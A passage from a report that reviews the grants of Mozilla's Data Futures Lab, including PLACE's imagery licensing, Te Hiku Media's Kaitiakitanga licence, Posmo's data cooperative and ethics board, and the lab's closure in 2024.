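Only organisations can join the "PLACE Community" and get the images. Under the membership agreement, PLACE (2024) screens each applicant and normally charges at least $1,000 a year. Members get a seat and a vote on a working group for technical matters, pricing and licensing, or governance. An organisation that leaves must destroy its copies and certify that it has done so. This requirement gives PLACE a legal remedy that the forest village lacks, although PLACE still depends on the former member telling the truth.

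The research licence from PLACE (2024) lets researchers analyse the images and publish findings, but not republish the images or pass them to anyone else. Under the licence, "PLACE retains ownership of the Data at all times", which is hard to reconcile with the promise that governments own the data. The clause may just be loosely worded and meant to stop users from claiming ownership, but PLACE ought to fix it because it offers certainty about legal title.

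Commercial terms are less settled. Map Happenings described a one-off fee for each city, with a further fee for updated images. In the description of its structure, PLACE lists only research and non-commercial licences as active, and leaves the commercial licence for members to help develop. PLACE hopes fees for images of booming cities will eventually pay for mapping poorer ones. In May 2024, when it had 52 members, it did not yet have enough images to earn much from those fees.

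PLACE has kept expanding, and by May 2024 it had agreements with nine countries. Its early collections covered parts of Ghana, Ivory Coast, Kenya, Malawi, Anguilla, and the Turks and Caicos Islands. It has also mapped in Tuvalu. In 2025 it worked in St Vincent and the Grenadines with World Bank support, and late that year it began a project in Tonga, according to PLACE. Its engineers also support a government drone team in Nigeria.

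#### What residents can decide

The state owns PLACE's maps, and PLACE's community consists of organisations that pay to join, although the title of Mozilla's profile refers to "community ownership of maps". People whose houses appear in the images have no vote on who may use them. PLACE asks its members to follow the Locus Charter, a set of ten principles for the ethical use of location data. One is to "actively protect privacy and seek consent", according to Ordnance Survey's *Charter launched for location data*. For the photography itself, PLACE requires only the government's consent.

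PLACE blurs faces and number plates in its street images. This protects passers-by better than residents, because a house at a known location is easy to link to the people who live there.

In the Turks and Caicos Islands, people at community meetings use the street views to show officials exactly where it floods, according to Kevern DeBellott, the head of the islands' disaster department, in slides presented by PLACE (2025). The valuation office also uses PLACE's images, and models that included details taken from them explained 70–78% of the variation in sale prices. The same set of images might therefore help a resident get a drain repaired and also raise the official value of their house.

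People without formal title to their land have more to gain or lose from the images, and which it is depends mostly on the government that owns the images. PLACE argues that dated images can help these people prove they live there. But the government could also use the images to find and remove squatters, and the Turks and Caicos authorities already use them to monitor public land.

As a safeguard, PLACE screens governments before signing with them and can refuse to collect more images for any that break its principles, though they keep the images they already have. It has also appointed an independent ombudsman and set up a dispute process. A residents' association could join and vote if it passed the screening and paid $1,000. These measures let residents complain or lobby, but don't give them the right to decide.

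### Te Hiku Media and the Kaitiakitanga licence

Te Hiku Media is a small non-profit radio station near the northern tip of New Zealand that has worked in the Māori language for more than thirty years. Its 2022 infrastructure grant was separate from the lab's twelve prototype grants. Neither Mozilla Foundation nor Siegel Family Endowment gives the amount in its description of the award. Mozilla capped grants in the 2024 infrastructure round at $50,000 (*The Data Futures Lab welcomes its 2024 Infrastructure Fund awardees*, 2024), but that cap may not have applied in 2022.

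Te Hiku needed recordings to develop software that could process spoken Māori. In 2018 it launched a competition to gather them, The Spinoff reported. It used 300 hours of speech and DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source speech recognition software, to build language tools, including one that turns speech into text.

The station also had interviews and stories from Māori elders. It feared that if it posted them to a commercial site, a company could use them to train its own models and sell the result back to Māori speakers. "We were never going to put our treasures in a place like YouTube," Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku told Siegel. So Te Hiku built its own platform and wrote a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship.

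The Kaitiakitanga licence requires people to ask Te Hiku before using the data, whereas an ordinary open licence gives everyone permission in advance, usually on a few conditions. Anything people make with the data should belong to Māori and benefit them directly. Mahelona described asking as a form of respect. This is nearly the opposite of the approach in Mozilla's own Common Voice project, which collects donated speech in an open dataset that developers can use to build products. Mozilla deserves credit for in effect funding an alternative to its own model.

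The grant paid for documentation of the licence and the platform, with examples to help other Indigenous communities write their own licences. It was probably a minor part of Te Hiku's funding, since the station's language project, Papa Reo, had won a NZ$13 million investment in 2019. Scoop listed Mozilla's machine learning group among the project's collaborators.

Adoption of the licence is harder to establish than interest in it. In the case study, Siegel credits the licence with "spurring a movement of communities" but names no community that has adopted it or written its own version. Mahelona thought few people would have heard Te Hiku's story without Mozilla. Both Siegel and Mahelona had reason to speak well of the grant. Adopters are also hard to count because each community is meant to write different terms.

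In *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022), Te Hiku wrote that interest was growing but its small team could not respond to every request. It gives priority to Indigenous communities and to organisations committed to supporting their work on language and culture. This limits a licence that works by permission, because somebody has to read each request and decide.

Enforcement is a bigger problem. A licence binds only those who accept it, so it doesn't bind a company that copies recordings without asking. Te Hiku would first have to discover the copying, which is difficult once the recordings are in a model's training data. It might then have to bring a copyright claim in another country, against a company with far more money.

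Te Hiku controls where the recordings are kept as well as the terms of their use. This works best for the recordings used to train its language tools, since people can use a transcription service without receiving the recordings themselves. The elders' stories are harder to protect this way because Te Hiku wants people to hear them, and anyone who can play a recording can usually copy it.

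## The 2023 grants for donated data, and the end of the lab

In October 2022 the lab opened a call for its third cohort, on the theme of data donation, with $400,000 for four awards. Mozilla Foundation wanted applicants to have a working prototype and either an existing group of contributors or a convincing way to recruit one within a year. It was "especially interested" in projects that let contributors decide together how their data is used, but did not require this.

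The call drew 105 applications from 31 countries. In March 2023 the lab picked five projects instead of four and offered each up to $100,000, according to Mozilla Foundation's *We're supporting five new projects building crowdsourced datasets for the public good* (2023). Posmo, a Swiss cooperative, collects records of how people travel. Tidepool collects data from diabetes devices, the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) tests for internet censorship, and Tattle makes a browser plugin for people who face abuse online. The fifth, DataKind, fits the theme loosely because it planned to combine data that already existed. The lab had hoped for more projects from the Global South, but only Tattle, in India, was based there.

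### Posmo

Roger Fischer and Lea Strohm founded Posmo, short for "positive mobility", in Zurich in 2020. Fischer, a product manager, had seen Silicon Valley companies race to build self-driving cars while doing little to protect the location data involved. The founders also thought cities were planning with poor information. Traffic data mostly covers cars, so a planner may know how many vehicles use a street but not how many people walk or cycle along it.

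Posmo's app records a phone's position every ten seconds, so a 20-minute bicycle ride produces about 120 points, according to Smart City Dialog's *ISCN Global Mixer*, an account of a talk by Fischer. Software uses these points and the phone's sensors to work out whether the person was walking, cycling, driving or on a train, and fills in any gaps. It might divide a shopping trip into a walk to the bicycle, a ride to the supermarket, a walk round the shop and a ride home. The app shows users the distance, time and carbon emissions of their trips. Posmo pools the records to make products such as maps of where people cycle.

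Removing the names from such records does not make them anonymous. A trail that leaves the same house each morning and ends at the same office probably fits only one person. Yatsenko (2024), in *Purpose of mobility data usage and risk assessment*, cites a 98% chance of re-identifying people in mobility data using background knowledge. The risk must depend on how detailed the data is and how much the attacker already knows. Combining many people's trails lowers it, but the fitness app Strava still revealed the locations of American military bases.

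For this reason, Posmo keeps the raw data on its own server and sells only anonymised analyses. A data curator handles the technical security of each request. According to SocietyByte's *Posmo* (2022), an article in the online magazine of the Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH), staff still worked out the anonymisation by hand for each case in July 2022. According to BFH's *Posmo Ethical Data Market*, a later research project with the university aimed to automate that work and offer buyers synthetic data (artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones).

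#### How a request passes the ethics board

Every buyer also needs approval from an ethics board. SocietyByte's *Putting ethical principles into practice* (2024) describes the two-stage procedure. If a city wants to know which junctions cyclists avoid, for example, the board first compares the project's goals, risks and benefits with an ethical code that Posmo's members have approved. If the project fits the code and the risk is low, it can go ahead.

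An advertiser that wants to know what kind of people pass its billboards would probably have a harder time getting the board's approval, although Strohm listed advertisers among Posmo's possible customers in 2022. If the board has minor objections and sees a medium risk, it suspends the project and recommends changes, which for the advertiser might mean giving up a breakdown by age. If the objections are serious and the risk is high, it rejects the project and explains why.

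In the second stage, the board looks at the results of the analysis, including whether they comply with the law and how they might affect people. This can catch problems that the first stage can't. For example, the city's question about junctions is harmless, but the resulting map might show a lane that only one person ever cycles down.

Posmo records the requests it rejects as well as those it approves. The number of rejections would be a good test of the board, but SocietyByte does not give it, and its authors work at the institute that designed the board's ethical framework. The board's design also creates a conflict of interest, because the members who elect the board share in the revenue from the sales it approves.

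#### Votes and money

Each Posmo member has one vote. Members elect the ethics board and the administration that runs the cooperative, but they do not vote on each sale. Strohm explained in Mozilla Foundation's *This data cooperative wants Zurich to embrace active mobility* that constant requests for consent could overwhelm people, and that most are indifferent anyway. Worker Info Exchange had faced a similar problem with its drivers in 2021. Posmo therefore lets a committee decide on sales, but users can choose which of their data goes on the market and can stop taking part at any time.

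But only members can vote, and contributing data is not enough to become one. Members also have to buy shares, according to *The data cooperative* (Strohm, 2022). As of February 2024, membership was open only in Switzerland, according to *The cooperative as an emerging model for the data economy* (Fischer, 2024). So Posmo could have some contributors who are members and can vote, and others who can only give or withdraw consent.

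Part of the income from sales goes to the cooperative, which can pass some on to contributors according to how much they took part. Siegel Family Endowment describes this arrangement but gives no percentages. Organisations such as universities that collect data through Posmo also get credit when it sells their data. Individual payments are likely to be small. If a city paid 10,000 francs for an analysis and half was split among 1,000 people who had supplied equal amounts of data, each would get 5 francs.

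Money may not be the best incentive. Yatsenko cites research in which offers of payment made people more worried about their data and more suspicious of the collector's motives. Posmo's participants repeatedly told the cooperative that they wanted to know what their data was used for and what decisions it led to.

#### The Zurich trial

The main test of the model was a data donation project in Zurich, which began in August 2022. ZHdK, the city's arts university, lists the partners as Posmo, the city, the University of Zurich and a foundation that works on public discussion of risk. Residents recorded their trips with the app, and the city hoped to use the results to plan cycle routes and adapt to climate change. The city thought it risky for a public body to store detailed location data, so Posmo collected the data and gave the city only anonymous totals. This made the cooperative useful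 to the city, as the buyer, as well as to the contributors.

According to Smart City Dialog, Posmo's maps of cyclists and pedestrians helped balance data that had mostly been about cars. The maps probably have their own bias, because people who volunteer for a sustainable transport project are likely to cycle more than other people and to live in different places.

#### What became of Posmo

The Mozilla grant was meant to pay for criteria for sharing data and an approval process run by the ethics board. Posmo later published ethics criteria for organisations that handle other people's data. It also strengthened its governance and researched why people take part, according to Siegel. This work can't be credited to Mozilla alone, because Posmo had other backers, including the Migros Pioneer Fund, which supported a year-long pilot.

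It is much less clear whether the data market ever covered its costs. Neither Siegel nor Mozilla gives Posmo's sales or membership figures. Fischer acknowledged that a cooperative finds it harder to raise money than its competitors and takes longer to make decisions.

Siegel also mentions "a switch in the way that data is collected" but does not explain it. Siegel may mean a move from tracking people to asking them about streets. Posmo's *CityServer*, a presentation from January 2024, offers cities digital tools in which tracking is just one layer. It gives more space to photographs of cycle routes and to VelObserver, which lets cyclists rate the paths in their municipality, according to *VelObserver* by Prototype Fund (a separate Swiss programme). A rating of a street reveals much less about a person than a trail of their movements, so it needs less protection. But VelObserver already existed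 in 2022, and Posmo was still showing its tracking app in February 2024, so this may not be the switch Siegel meant.

VelObserver has outlasted the grant. In May Der Deutsche Fahrradpreis (2026), a German cycling award, gave its prize for service and communication to "VelObserver für Schulen", a version for schools. Pupils record and rate their routes to help map safe ways to cycle to school. The winner, Posmo GmbH, is a limited company in Munich. It shares the cooperative's name and uses the same tool, so the two are very likely connected, but the announcement does not explain how. The difference in legal form matters because a limited company answers to its shareholders, and supplying data to it does not give pupils a vote.

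### Tidepool, OONI, Tattle and DataKind

Tidepool, a non-profit in San Francisco, makes software for people with diabetes. Its Big Data Donation Project lets users donate anonymised data from their devices to research. The data is valuable because the devices measure people in everyday life, including at night and on holiday, while a clinic sees them a few times a year.

Tidepool planned to use the grant to write a "blanket real-world evidence protocol". Real-world evidence comes from patients' ordinary lives and care rather than controlled trials. A blanket protocol would presumably let many studies run under one approved plan, which would save researchers time. But the broader the plan, the less donors can know in advance about the studies that will use their data. Tidepool also planned interviews to find out what the donated data had achieved so far, which suggests it did not yet have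 a good way to measure this.

OONI's volunteers run software that checks whether websites load on their internet connection. Between 2012 and 2023, OONI published more than a billion measurements from 241 countries and territories. One failed test is weak evidence of blocking, since the site may be down. Blocking is more likely if volunteers test the same site on several networks on the same day and it fails on only one. The lab funded a new version of OONI Run, a tool for coordinating such tests. OONI planned to spread it through 41 digital rights organisations.

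OONI publishes its data openly, so a vote on who may use it would make little sense. Volunteers can't control what happens to their results, so they need to know the risks before they run a test. The data is more about networks than people, but testing banned sites could still get a volunteer into trouble in some countries.

Tattle's plugin, Uli, gives social media users tools to respond together to gender-based abuse. One tool is a crowdsourced list of abusive terms, which the plugin can hide. The grant was to develop new ways for users to label and report abuse. The terms that contributors add affect what other users see. Choosing them takes judgement, because friends may jokingly use a word that would be an insult from a stranger.

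DataKind, an American non-profit, worked with the Black Wealth Data Center on an interactive tool about unequal access to broadband in the United States. The project aimed to combine scattered data to show where "digital deserts" are and which communities they affect. A local official could use the tool to argue for investment in a badly served neighbourhood. The residents did not donate anything, so the question of whether contributors should have a vote hardly applies to them. They might still care how others use the results, for example if an internet provider used them to identify unprofitable areas.

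Posmo is the only one of the five projects for which Mozilla described contributors having any power over how their data is later used. Tidepool and OONI relied on people's consent to take part. The lab had begun with complaints about a lack of collective rights, and by 2023 it was mostly funding datasets that served a public purpose. Such datasets can do a lot of good, but the organisations that run them still make the decisions.

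Siegel's case study profiles only three grantees in any detail, so its lack of results for Tidepool, OONI, Tattle and DataKind is not a sign that they failed.

### The infrastructure grants

Alongside the twelve prototype grants, the lab made eight infrastructure grants for tools and standards that other projects could use. The first three went to the Data Rights Protocol in 2021, Te Hiku Media's licence in 2022 and the Data Nutrition Project in 2023. The 2023 grant was for a meeting about how to audit datasets, which means checking what is in them and whether they suit a given use.

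The other five grants came in March 2024, and all were for work on data for AI. Mozilla said more than 250 applicants from 54 countries competed for awards of up to $50,000. One went to the Data Provenance Initiative, which had traced the origins and licences of more than 2,000 datasets used to train language models. Another went to researchers at Imperial College London for software that checks whether synthetic data still exposes the people it was modelled on.

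Two of the other grantees continued the work on language and licensing that the lab had supported at Te Hiku. The FLAIR Initiative planned to build speech recognition for an Indigenous language from about 500 phrases, to limit the burden on the few remaining speakers. The Data Science Law Lab at the University of Pretoria planned a new data licence for cases where ordinary open licences make exploitation easier. Fundación Vía Libre, in Argentina, set out to build a dataset of local stereotypes that organisations could use to test language models for discrimination.

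### The end of the lab

Those were the lab's last grants. By November 2024 it had "ceased as a standalone initiative", according to Siegel Family Endowment. Siegel said the lab's success had inspired the wider Mozilla Foundation to adopt its approach to funding and support, but did not name a programme that took over. In August 2026 Mozilla Foundation still had a web page that described the lab in the present tense and asked funders to support it.

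Also in November 2024, the Mozilla Foundation cut about 30% of its staff, or around 36 people by the estimate in TechRadar's *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30% of staff, ends advocacy work*. Contrary to the headline, a spokesman said the foundation had not dropped advocacy, though it was ending some of its past work. The article does not mention the lab, which may have closed before the cuts, so the timing alone is not enough to connect the two.

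Over its life the lab gave $1.5 million to 20 projects, according to Siegel. The twelve prototype grants could have cost at most $1.2 million, which would leave $300,000 for the eight infrastructure grants. Five of those could have cost $250,000 in total, leaving only $50,000 for the other three. If the lab instead kept to its original $400,000 for the 2023 cohort and split it five ways, there would have been enough for the three early infrastructure grants to be $50,000 each, like the later ones. This is a guess, since the $1.5 million may be rounded and some projects may have received less than the maximum.

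Siegel also counts 383 projects submitted to the lab's open calls. At least 355 of them were submitted to the 2023 cohort's call or the 2024 infrastructure round, so most came late in the lab's existence.

The lab did not judge itself mainly by whether its grantees survived. Morachimo said it hoped their tools and practices would serve as models for others, and never assumed that each grantee would become a market leader. Champika Fernando, the lab's former director, said the aim was to learn from an organisation's experiment even if the organisation failed. This standard is reasonable for a fund that makes small grants for untested ideas, but it is very easy to meet, because people can learn something from almost any project.

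The case study, written by one of the lab's funders, is the main retrospective on the lab. It relies heavily on interviews with the lab's staff and grantees, and its account of them is generous. For example, it says the lab supported "dozens" of projects, although it counts 20 funded projects. It also cites The Drivers Cooperative's 9,000 drivers as evidence that grantees' work reached thousands of people, although few of those drivers drove for the cooperative.

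The case study's treatment of failure is a bigger problem, given how the lab defined success. It calls a change in data collection the most notable of Posmo's "pivots and bumps" but doesn't explain what Posmo changed or why, so other data cooperatives can't learn from the change.
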